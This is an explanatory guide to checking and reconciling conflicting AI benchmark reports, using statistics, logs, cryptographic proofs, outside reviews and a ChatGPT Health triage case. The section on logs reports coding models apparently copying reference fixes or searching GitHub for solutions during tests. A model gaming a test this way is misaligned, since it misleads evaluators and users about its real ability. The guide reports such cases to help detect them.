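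OpenAI reported that o3 scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used 180 problems, but 45 correct answers would be 25.0% and 46 would be 25.6%. So OpenAI averaged several runs, or the number of problems was different. This mismatch does not explain the gap between OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10%, but readers can ask OpenAI what caused it.

A score that passes this test can still be wrong, and the test cannot detect errors when a benchmark has many questions or the report rounds heavily. Every score with one decimal place is possible on a benchmark with at least 1,000 questions, and every whole percentage is possible with at least 100. The invented medical scores of 86% and 71% on 200 questions therefore pass automatically. The test also does not apply to benchmarks that give partial credit, such as ARC-AGI-3.

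### Item-level results and logs

With item-level results, a reader can recalculate the score and its standard error, mark the answers again, and compare two teams question by question. In the medical dispute, the second team recorded 30 fewer correct answers than the first. The questions on which it lost those points are a clue to the cause:

| Pattern in the second team's lost answers | Likely cause |
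|---|---|
| The answers are empty or break off | The host or the length limit |
| The answers are right but worded unusually | The marking program |
| The lost answers come in one block | A technical failure during the run |
| The questions concern recent medical guidelines | Web search or a different snapshot |
| The losses are scattered, and the second team did better on some questions | Chance, the prompt or the reasoning setting |

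A log also shows how the model reached each answer. In a programming test, the log lists every command the model ran and every file it opened.

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes the case of IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model that beat much larger models on SWE-bench and attracted a lot of attention in the days after its release. A developer known as Xeophon then found that the test environment apparently contained each project's complete version history, including changes made after the bug report. Those changes included the fixes, and the model had read them instead of solving the problems.

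The score alone could not have revealed the copying, because the copied fixes passed the tests. Inspecting the environment shows that a model could have read the fixes, and the log shows whether it did. The log also limits how much the copying could have raised the score. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, and its log shows that it looked up the fix for 60 of those 400. It might have solved all, some or none of the 60 unaided, so its score without copying would lie between 68% and 80%. Only a test in an environment without the fixes could narrow that range.

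Logs can also reveal occasional copying. Superconductor, a software company, found twelve coding-agent runs whose work logs contained commands searching GitHub for the reference solution. Ten of the runs used the model Grok 4.5 and two used Composer 2.5. Superconductor has since taken precautions similar to Epoch AI's.

A log cannot reveal contamination, because a model that memorized a fix during training just outputs it. Readers also depend on the tester to publish complete logs of every run, since a tester who publishes only some logs can leave out the unfavorable ones.

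### Outputs that anyone can verify

Readers can check some results without knowing anything about the test. The Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had worked on for decades, concerns polynomial maps. These turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant, calculated from a map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first.

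By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

To verify a counterexample of this kind, a reader calculates the determinant to confirm that it is a nonzero constant, then checks that the map sends two different points to the same result. Such a map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one result back to two points. Both checks are necessary. The map that turns (x, y) into (x², y) sends (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to the same point, but its determinant is 2x, which is not constant, so it does not contradict the conjecture. An algebra program can do these calculations, and the answer does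 not depend on who found the map or how.

In a computer-checked proof, software confirms every step, but the reader should still check that the formal statement matches the announced result.

#### Why success and failure count differently

One verified success refutes the claim that a model cannot do something, but failures show only that particular attempts failed under particular conditions. If a model fails all 20 independent attempts at a problem, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate still extends to 16%, and after 100 straight failures it extends to 3.7%. These limits apply only to the same prompt, tools and harness. As the puzzle games showed, a model may do far better when it can keep its earlier reasoning.

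A report of 100 failures and a report of one verified success can both be accurate. They conflict only if the first report concludes that the model cannot do the task. The reader should then reject that conclusion but can keep the 100 failures as evidence that success is rare in that setup.

A success counts only if the model produced it. The algebra proves that the Jacobian conjecture is false, but showing that Fable found the counterexample requires other evidence, such as the transcript of the conversation.

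#### What the output leaves out

In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) argues that announcements of AI discoveries usually lack this evidence. Without the transcript, readers can't tell how much of the idea came from the people who wrote the prompts. They also don't know how many attempts failed, so they can't tell from a published success whether the model succeeds nearly always or hardly ever. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

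Mossel also doubts that outsiders can tell whether a result is new, since it may appear in the training data in another language or in different terms. This objection is serious for an obscure lemma but weaker for a famous conjecture, because specialists would probably have noticed a published counterexample. To settle such questions, Mossel wants developers to publish the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself and the full transcript. Major commercial developers do not publish their training data, but a research team can usually publish its own transcript.

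Mossel cites two older cases that show how different parts of a claim can fail. DeepMind's AlphaTensor produced new methods for multiplying matrices, but Kauers and Moosbauer later showed that standard search techniques could find some of them. The methods still worked, but they were weaker evidence of superhuman ability. A 2023 study reported that an AI system called GNoME had discovered 2.2 million new crystal structures. Cheetham and Seshadri later argued that many were unstable or trivial variations on known compounds. Here the output itself was in doubt, because no quick calculation settles whether a proposed material is stable, new and useful.

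### Reviewers with private access

A developer that keeps evidence private for safety or commercial reasons can still let an outside reviewer see it. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. METR was to publish its conclusions and as much of the evidence as it could share.

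The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

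#### The August risk report

METR had access to private documents, so it could check a claim that outsiders had to take on trust. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

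The public wording may have been literally true, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to the threshold. That matters because a threshold can trigger further safety measures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

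METR had also criticised the previous risk report, from February, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few participants and loosely framed questions (METR, 2026). A reviewer that publishes criticism like this is more believable when it agrees with the company on another point, because agreement from a reviewer that always agreed would have a likelihood ratio near 1.

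#### Conclusions that rest on withheld evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the acceleration assessment. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

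A reader can rely on METR more for some claims than for others. The estimate that the pace of progress has roughly doubled has some published support. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. A reader who ignored the redacted evidence would still have reason to believe that progress had sped up, but would be less sure by how much. Outsiders cannot fully check these figures either, because they include models that Anthropic has not released.

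The claims about causes have much less public support. METR guesses that AI is responsible for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so readers have only METR's word for that finding.

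How METR interpreted the redacted evidence is a bigger concern than its honesty. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the models and depends on companies for future access. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have noticed a reading that both sides missed, but they cannot look for one in data they have not seen.

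Before the assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, made a related argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could simply verify, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. A financial auditor also works from private records, but readers know from accounting rules what the auditor checked. Without such rules, readers have to trust the reviewer's judgement as well as its access to the records.

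#### What a reviewer can disclose

A reviewer can make its conclusions easier to judge by stating the terms of the review and what the company removed. METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed from its evaluation of GPT-5 and wrote that the removals did not change the conclusions or the tone. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but had redacted nothing.

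| METR review | What readers could not see | Effect on the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Sato) | Details of a checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background | None, according to Sato |
| Misalignment risk (Jurkovic and colleagues) | No text redacted from the review | None |
| Research acceleration (METR) | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | The conclusions depend partly on this evidence |

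A report with no redactions can still rely on evidence that readers cannot see. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also had no specific redactions to comment on, but the report it reviewed relied heavily on unpublished tests and a staff survey. METR tried to mark each place where unpublished evidence had influenced its conclusions.

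For the acceleration assessment, METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A reviewer could help readers further by giving two estimates, one from the public evidence alone and one from all the evidence. If both were close to two, the redactions would have little effect on that figure. If the estimate from public evidence were only 1.3, readers would know that the higher estimate depended on material they could not check.

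### Technical proofs

Cryptography and specialised hardware can replace some of this trust. The available methods differ greatly in cost and in what they prove.

#### Published hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, while changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Designers of these functions aim to make it practically impossible to find another file with the same string. A team can use a hash to fix its test in advance without revealing the questions:

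1. Before the test, the team puts the questions, answer key and marking rules into one file.
2. It publishes the file's hash in a dated record that it cannot edit later.
3. After the test, it gives the file to readers or, if the questions must stay secret, to an auditor.
4. They calculate the hash again. If it matches, the file has not changed since the team published the hash.

Hashing the list of questions and publishing the hash before a test takes seconds on an ordinary computer. If the first medical team had done this, readers could be sure it didn't drop difficult questions after seeing the answers. A team can also hash a log as soon as a run ends, so that any later edit can be detected.

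A matching hash does not prove that the log was genuine when it was hashed or that the questions were good. The team could also hash the logs of 27 runs and reveal only the best one. Readers can detect this only if the team has to register every run in the same public place.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider publishes a hash, a compact record of the numbers inside the model as it answers, and a checker with the same weights recalculates those numbers. A large difference shows that someone changed the model or the prompt. Tiny rounding differences between machines would change an ordinary hash, so *TOPLOC* uses one that tolerates them. The method suits open-weight models, but for a closed model the developer would have to give the checker access to the weights.

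#### Trusted hardware

Some chips can certify which software they are running:

1. As the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software loaded on it.
2. The chip signs this hash with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
3. A checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with the expected value for the agreed model and harness.
4. If they match, the checker accepts results signed by that machine.

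The model runs normally, so this method avoids the enormous calculations that a mathematical proof requires. Companies already use it. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes Google's Private AI Compute, in which a machine receives its credentials only after its hash matches Google's internal reference values. That match reassures Google, but an outside reader could make the same check only if Google published the expected values and enough about the software to show what they represent.

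The reader must also trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the secret key or tampered with the machine. If the certified harness has a scoring bug, the hardware will still certify the wrong score.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) applies this to test scores, using a type of proof that is short and quick to check:

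1. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them.
2. It runs the model on the benchmark and generates a proof that those weights produced the stated results.
3. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.
4. A customer can later demand a proof that an answer came from the same weights, so the developer cannot test one model and sell another.

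The paper demonstrated the method on models no larger than small transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. Computing time is the main obstacle. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported in February that the best zero-knowledge methods were still thousands of times slower than running a language model normally.

By November the overhead had fallen considerably. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves which committed model produced each response. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. If the price rose in proportion, a benchmark run that normally costs $100 would cost $7,000 to $9,500 with proofs. That is too much for everyday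 use, but a developer could afford it for one important score, or prove only a random sample of the answers.

Such a proof could show whether two medical teams had tested the same weights, but it could not show that those weights had never been trained on the questions, or how many other models the developer had tried before choosing this one. If the answer key was wrong, the proof would confirm only that the developer had calculated the score correctly from that key.

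## Combining conflicting reports into one judgement

After these checks, several credible reports may still disagree. Averaging them is appropriate only if they estimate the same quantity. When they differ in a condition known to matter, as GPT-6 Astra's scores from two harnesses did, it is better to give a separate result for each condition.

### Weighted averages and the scale factor

Suppose three teams test the same snapshot on medical questions under what seem to be the same conditions. They report 70 ± 2, 72 ± 3 and 55 ± 3, where the second number is the standard error in percentage points. A more precise report should count for more, so statisticians weight each score x by 1/s², where s is its standard error:

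mean = Σ(x/s²) / Σ(1/s²), with a standard error of 1/√Σ(1/s²)

A reviewer can test whether the reports agree by calculating chi-squared (χ²), the sum of (x − mean)²/s² over all the reports, where x is each report's result and s is its standard error. If the standard errors are right and the teams measured the same thing, χ² should be about N − 1 for N reports.

| Report | Weight (1/s²) | Weight × score | Contribution to χ² |
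|---|---|---|---|
| 70 ± 2 | 0.250 | 17.50 | 2.34 |
| 72 ± 3 | 0.111 | 8.00 | 2.84 |
| 55 ± 3 | 0.111 | 6.11 | 15.84 |
| Total | 0.472 | 31.61 | 21.0 |

The mean is 31.61/0.472 = 66.9, with a standard error of 1.5. But χ² is 21.0, when it should be about 2 if the reports differ only by chance. Chance would produce a value this high only about once in 37,000 cases, so the standard error is far too small.

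Physicists often have to combine measurements that disagree. The Particle Data Group (PDG) does this for properties such as the masses and lifetimes of particles, and PDG's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) explains its method. When χ² is somewhat too high, at least one team has probably underestimated its error. PDG usually can't tell which one, so it assumes that all of them did so by the same factor:

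S = √(χ²/(N − 1))

Here S is √(21.0/2) = 3.2. Multiplying the standard error by S raises it from 1.5 to 4.7, and the mean stays at 66.9.

PDG uses this scale factor only for moderate disagreement. When χ²/(N − 1) is very large, it may publish no average, or make an educated guess at the error. In the invented case this ratio is 10.5, so a physicist might well refuse to average the reports. Without the third report, the mean would be 70.6 ± 1.7, and the other two would agree well.

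A reader should not drop the 55% just because it is the odd one out. The first two teams might have used the same faulty answer key. PDG cites a study by the physicist Barry Taylor, who found that when measurements disagree, the majority is wrong fairly often, and that the choice of data matters more than the choice of formula.

With only two reports, the scale factor adds little. In the invented medical dispute, the weighted mean of 86% and 71% is about 80%, with a scaled standard error of about 7 points, so the result covers nearly the whole range between the two scores, which the reader already knew. The 80% is also partly an artefact of the weighting. Both teams asked 200 questions, but the standard error of a percentage shrinks as the score approaches 100%, so the formula gives the higher score more weight. Pooling the answers gives 78.5%.

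PDG leaves several kinds of result out of its averages, including those that give no error, depend on assumptions it questions, or are not independent of other results. With few exceptions, it also leaves out preprints. Applying all these rules to AI would leave little to average, but the rule about independence is essential because copied scores add no new evidence.

Reports can also share part of their error. Suppose the teams that got 70% and 72% used the same answer key, and its faults could have moved both scores by about 3 points in the same direction. The reader should first take the weighted average of the two scores, which is 70.6 ± 1.7, and then include the shared error, which raises the uncertainty to √(1.7² + 3²) = 3.4 points. More reports that use the same key can reduce the 1.7 but not the 3.

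### Why three reports barely support a random-effects model

The weighted mean assumes that every report estimates the same value. Statisticians call this a common-effect model. Bender (2025) contrasts it with a random-effects model, which assumes that the studies estimate different values. In AI testing, each team's small choices would give its test a slightly different true score. The random-effects model would estimate both the average of those scores and their spread, τ.

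The weights become 1/(s² + τ²). A common formula estimates τ at 8.1 points for the three invented reports, which gives a mean of 65.8 with a standard error of 4.9. Because τ is much larger than any report's standard error, the three reports now have almost equal weight, and the mean moves towards the low score.

The result looks much like the one from the scale factor, but it estimates something different, the average score over all the setups that teams like these might have used. A buyer who will use one particular setup may have little interest in that average. The prediction interval Bender suggests is more useful to that buyer, because it shows where the result of another study might fall.

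Three reports are too few to estimate τ precisely. Its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 58 points, so the true spread could be small or very large. With a standard correction for small numbers of studies, the 95% interval for the mean runs from 43% to 89%. *Suitable methods for evidence syntheses with very few studies* (2018), from IQWiG, Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments, warns that two to four studies cannot give a reliable estimate of how much results vary. With so few AI reports, listing the scores with their conditions is usually more informative than combining them.

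### Adjusting for suspected bias

Both kinds of average treat a careless test and a careful one alike if their standard errors are equal. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, worked out a way to adjust for suspected faults. They applied it to eight studies of an injection that prevents some pregnant women from forming antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one was a randomised trial, and the doses and patients varied. Their method has four main steps:

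1. The assessors write down the exact question they want to answer.
2. For each study, they describe an ideal version without any faults in its conduct.
3. They compare the real study with the ideal one to find internal biases, such as comparing patients from different years. They then compare the ideal study with the question to find external biases, such as a different dose.
4. For each bias, every assessor marks a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the true size of the bias as not.

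The middle of each bias range shifts the study's result, and the width of the range adds to the study's error. Studies with large or uncertain biases therefore count for less.

Before the adjustment, the combined odds ratio was 0.28, meaning that the injection cut the odds of forming antibodies by 72%. Afterwards the odds ratio was 0.25 and the injection still clearly worked, but the variance had almost tripled and the 95% interval had widened from 0.17–0.46 to 0.11–0.56.

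The adjustment depends on the assessors' judgement. The four assessors' separate results ranged only from 0.25 to 0.31, but they wrote the paper together and could share a mistaken view. Turner and colleagues also did not allow for biases shared by several studies, so they expect that the adjusted errors are still too small. They defend using judgement by arguing that the usual practice needs even stronger judgements, because reviewers exclude some studies on somewhat arbitrary grounds and treat the rest as perfect.

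Two readers could apply a simple version of this to the medical dispute. Reader A thinks that undisclosed choices raised the first team's score by 0 to 8 points and that a poor marking program lowered the second team's by 0 to 6. Reader B puts the same two effects at 0 to 2 and 0 to 12 points.

| | First report | Second report | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 86 ± 2.5 | 71 ± 3.2 | 80 ± 2.0 |
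| Reader A | 82 ± 4.7 | 74 ± 4.4 | 78 ± 3.2 |
| Reader B | 85 ± 2.7 | 77 ± 6.8 | 84 ± 2.5 |

In both cases the adjusted reports no longer clearly conflict, but the readers end up six points apart because they judge the tests differently. Someone who reads "84 ± 2.5" without the ranges behind it would not know that the result depends on that judgement.

Measurements of past biases can make such ranges less subjective. In *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, Rhodes, Turner and colleagues set out to combine these measurements with expert assessments of each medical trial. Few such measurements exist for AI tests. The one-point average gap between developers' scores and Epoch AI's on GPQA Diamond is a start, but it would be a poor guide to the bias in a test that uses a different harness or a language model as judge.

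### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Many claims, such as that a model "answers medical questions as well as a specialist", are not a single number. A reader can judge such a claim by multiplying the prior odds that it is true by each report's likelihood ratio, provided that the reports are independent.

Suppose the reader starts with even odds that a claim is true, and that a test would favour the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false. A favourable report then multiplies the odds by 80/20 = 4. Two independent favourable reports multiply them by 4 × 4 = 16, which makes the odds 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17 or about 94%.

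If both teams used the same questions, the second report adds much less evidence, because a single leak of those questions could have made both results favourable. Its likelihood ratio should therefore use the probability of the second report *given the first*. Suppose that probability is 90% if the claim is true and 75% if it is false. The ratio then falls from 4 to 90/75 = 1.2.

Suppose a third team uses its own questions and reports a result against the claim. The probability of this result is 20% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false, a ratio of 1/4.

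| Reports | Combined ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One favourable | 4 | 80% |
| Two favourable, independent | 16 | 94% |
| Two favourable, same questions | 4.8 | 83% |
| Two favourable and independent, one against | 4 | 80% |
| Two favourable with the same questions, one against | 1.2 | 55% |

The last two rows each have two favourable reports and one unfavourable, so counting reports would score them the same, but their probabilities differ by 25 points. A shared harness has a similar effect if a fault in it could have produced both favourable results. If the teams shared only a trivial detail, the reports remain nearly independent.

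All these probabilities are guesses, so a reader should repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest values that seem reasonable. If the answer hardly changes, the guesses do not need to be exact.

### When equally competent judges disagree

Two analysts can read the same reports and still disagree about what they show. Philosophers call people "peers" when they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers as a group began to study disagreements between peers in detail only in this century.

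Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, quote an example from the philosopher David Christensen. Five friends split a restaurant bill, and two of them work out each person's share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, neither has a good reason to favour their own answer, so Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and take the other's answer as seriously as their own.

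Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this equal-weight view in general. Elga argues that rejecting it leads to the absurd result that people could come to think themselves better judges than a peer just by noticing that they often disagree and assuming that the peer made most of the mistakes.

The main objection to the equal-weight view is that it leaves out what the evidence supports. Suppose two analysts study item-level results that make it 90% probable that a marking fault caused the gap between two scores. One says 90%, and the other misreads the results and says 30%. If they average their estimates, both move to 60%, although the first was right. If both had misread the results and said 20% and 40%, they would settle on 30%, and their agreement would make a bad estimate look reasonable.

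Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, therefore proposes the total-evidence view, in which a reasonable response depends on both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees. The analyst who said 90% should become a little less confident, while the other analyst should revise their estimate much more.

This is hard to put into practice, because the analyst who misread the results also believes their reading is correct. If both analysts stay close to their original opinions, they will have learned nothing from the disagreement. But the equal-weight view has a similar difficulty. Weatherson notes that it is itself a philosophical position. Equally able philosophers disagree about it, so its supporters should not, by their own standard, be confident that it is true.

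The total-evidence view is more useful to a reader with access to the record, who can ask both analysts which answers they relied on, look at those answers and give more weight to the better reading. Without the record, the analysts' opinions are almost the only evidence, and both views lead to an estimate near 60%. Suspending judgement is often reasonable when, as here, a reader cannot tell which of two judges is right. Kelly notes that many people find this obvious when two equally well-placed spectators disagree about which horse won a race.

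Averaging analysts' estimates is wrong when they have separate evidence. If two analysts start from even odds and each reaches 80% from an independent test, averaging gives 80%, but multiplying the tests' likelihood ratios gives 94%. Testing teams usually have separate results, so readers should generally combine those results by multiplying and keep equal-weight averaging for analysts who have read the same material.

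### How a composite index hides these choices

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number, and someone has to choose the benchmarks and their weights. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 on its Intelligence Index, the fourth-highest score. Within days, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of the index, on which the model scored 46. Pearl (2026) reported in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated, Dealing a Major Blow* that the model had fallen to ninth. Its gap to the leader grew from 3 points to 12.

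The firm had removed three of the index's ten tests, added two and replaced three others with revised versions. It had also changed the weights. In version 4.3, they were 30% for agents, 30% for general tests, 20% for coding and 20% for science, according to an archived post by Artificial Analysis. In the new index, knowledge work, coding, science and general tests each count for 25%.

Kimi K3.1 Pro still had the best score of all on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, but that test counts for only 10% of the index. It did much worse on three others:

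| Test | Weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Share of the 12-point gap | Questions or answers private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 34% | 59% | 3.8 points | No |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 37% | 68% | 3.1 points | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 45% | 61% | 1.6 points | Yes |

These three tests make up 35% of the index and account for about 8.5 points of the 12-point gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leader, Opus 5.5.

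Pearl linked the fall to the larger share of private tests, which are meant to limit contamination. Artificial Analysis (2026) had said that an earlier revision, in September, had the same purpose, and the private share has since risen from 40% to 60%. But in the last column, taken from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, about 7 of the 12 points come from two tests that are not private. Secrecy therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although Terminal-Bench-Science is so new that developers had little time to train on it. Pearl also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who said that Chinese labs had not prioritized mathematics and science. The low science scores fit this explanation but do not prove it, because a model that had trained on older science questions would also do worse on new ones.

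The 55 and the 46 are both correct, but averaging them would make no sense because they measure different mixtures of tasks. For a company that needs a model for command-line work, the Terminal-Bench score is more useful than either. The index score also depends on the settings. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum reasoning effort but 35 at low effort, well below Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as examiners can compare students who sat different exams. The index doesn't use fixed weights, and a model gains more from a good result on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. But each model still gets only one overall score, so a model that is strong on the command line and weak in science can score the same as one that is average at both.

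### When to suspend judgement

A reader should suspend judgement when the remaining explanations of a conflict lead to different answers and nothing in the record favours one of them. The reader can still accept what the reports have in common. For example, if one sound test gives 86% and another 71%, the reader can leave the exact score open and still believe that the model gets well over half of such questions right.

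Decisions can't always wait, and how much proof they need depends on the cost of each possible error. Let A be the cost of acting on a claim that turns out to be false, and B the cost of rejecting one that turns out to be true. If the claim has probability p, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pB. Acting is therefore better when

p > A/(A + B)

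In the likelihood-ratio example, the probability that the model matches a specialist was 80% if the two favourable tests were independent and 55% if they used the same questions. With invented costs, three decisions that depend on this claim might look like this:

| Decision | A : B | Probability needed | At 55% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model advise patients alone | 19 : 1 | 95% | No | No |
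| Let doctors consult it about difficult cases | 2 : 1 | 67% | No | Yes |
| Let medical students practise with it | 1 : 4 | 20% | Yes | Yes |

The reader can make the first and third decisions without resolving the conflict, because they are the same either way. Only the second depends on whether the favourable teams shared their questions, which is worth some effort to find out. Until then, it is reasonable to suspend judgement.

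For a dangerous capability, dismissing a true report is usually worse than taking unnecessary precautions. Suppose a report suggests that a model can help people attack power grids. If dismissing the report when it is true would do nine times as much harm as taking unnecessary precautions, a probability above 10% that it is true is enough to justify the precautions. A developer can therefore reasonably restrict a model because of a claim that would be much too weak to support an advertisement.

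### Agreeing in advance what would count

People on opposite sides of a dispute often find reasons to reject each new result. In an adversarial collaboration, a method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, they design a test together and agree beforehand which results would support each side. A neutral third party sometimes referees.

They can do this even when nobody can run the model again, provided that someone has saved its answers. Suppose the first medical team believes that the second team's marking program rejected many correct answers, and the second team denies it. They agree that two doctors, one chosen by each side, will mark all 200 of the second team's saved answers without seeing the original marks. A third doctor will settle any differences. The program had accepted 142 answers, and the first team's score was 172. Before the doctors start, both teams sign this table:

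| Correct answers after re-marking | Agreed conclusion |
|---|---|
| 165 or more | The marking program caused most of the gap, as the first team believed |
| 150 to 164 | The result supports neither team |
| 149 or fewer | The marking program was not the main cause, as the second team believed |

Without the middle row, each team could claim that an unclear result supports its position. The teams should also agree on how to handle unreadable answers and promise to publish whatever they find.

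The losing team may later think of a new objection, but readers can see that it accepted the test before it knew the result. Agreeing on a test also does not correct a mistake that both teams make. If both trust a faulty answer key, the doctors will apply it faithfully and the conclusion may be wrong.

If the teams refuse to cooperate, a reader can still write down which result would change their mind before opening the next report.

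## A full example: the ChatGPT Health triage dispute

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. In February, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, reported that it recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in about half of medical emergencies. In March, a second team argued that the test's format had caused the failures. Nobody can rerun the original test, because OpenAI keeps updating the product and users cannot choose the model behind it.

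### The two findings

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They collected 960 responses by running each of these 60 cases under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. In 51.6% of the responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health under-triaged, recommending less urgent care than the answer key required.

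The challenge came from Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), who posted the first version of *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* on 13 March. They tested five general models on 17 scenarios of their own, in 1,275 exam-style trials and 850 trials written like a patient's message. The patient style raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, to 70.1%. On one asthma case, three of the models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of trials when they had to choose a lettered answer, and in 100% when they could answer in their own words.

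It helps to write down what each side would have to show. The headline claim is that ChatGPT Health, in ordinary use, under-triaged about half of the emergencies people brought to it. The format claim is that it would have advised these patients correctly if the test had let it answer naturally. At most one of these claims can be true. Someone who has read only the two abstracts might give each claim a 40% chance of being true and leave 20% for neither. These figures and the later ones are rough judgements, but they show which steps matter.

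### Whether both teams tested the same system

The Mount Sinai team used the public website from 9 to 11 January and recorded the underlying model in its study log as a reasoning version of GPT-5 mini. The challengers used the programming interfaces of general models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test GPT-5 mini or ChatGPT Health, which combines a model with OpenAI's own instructions and settings.

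Their results can therefore show that the format of a triage test can change a score, but not that it changed this one. The two Claude models recommended emergency care for the asthma case in every trial with either format, so the effect does not extend to all general models. Confidence in the format claim drops from 40% to about 30%, and confidence in the headline claim stays the same.

### Whether they made the same claim

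Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged "more than half of cases that physicians determined required emergency care". Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it failed in 52% of cases that clinicians thought needed emergency attention. Both statements suggest a broad sample of emergencies.

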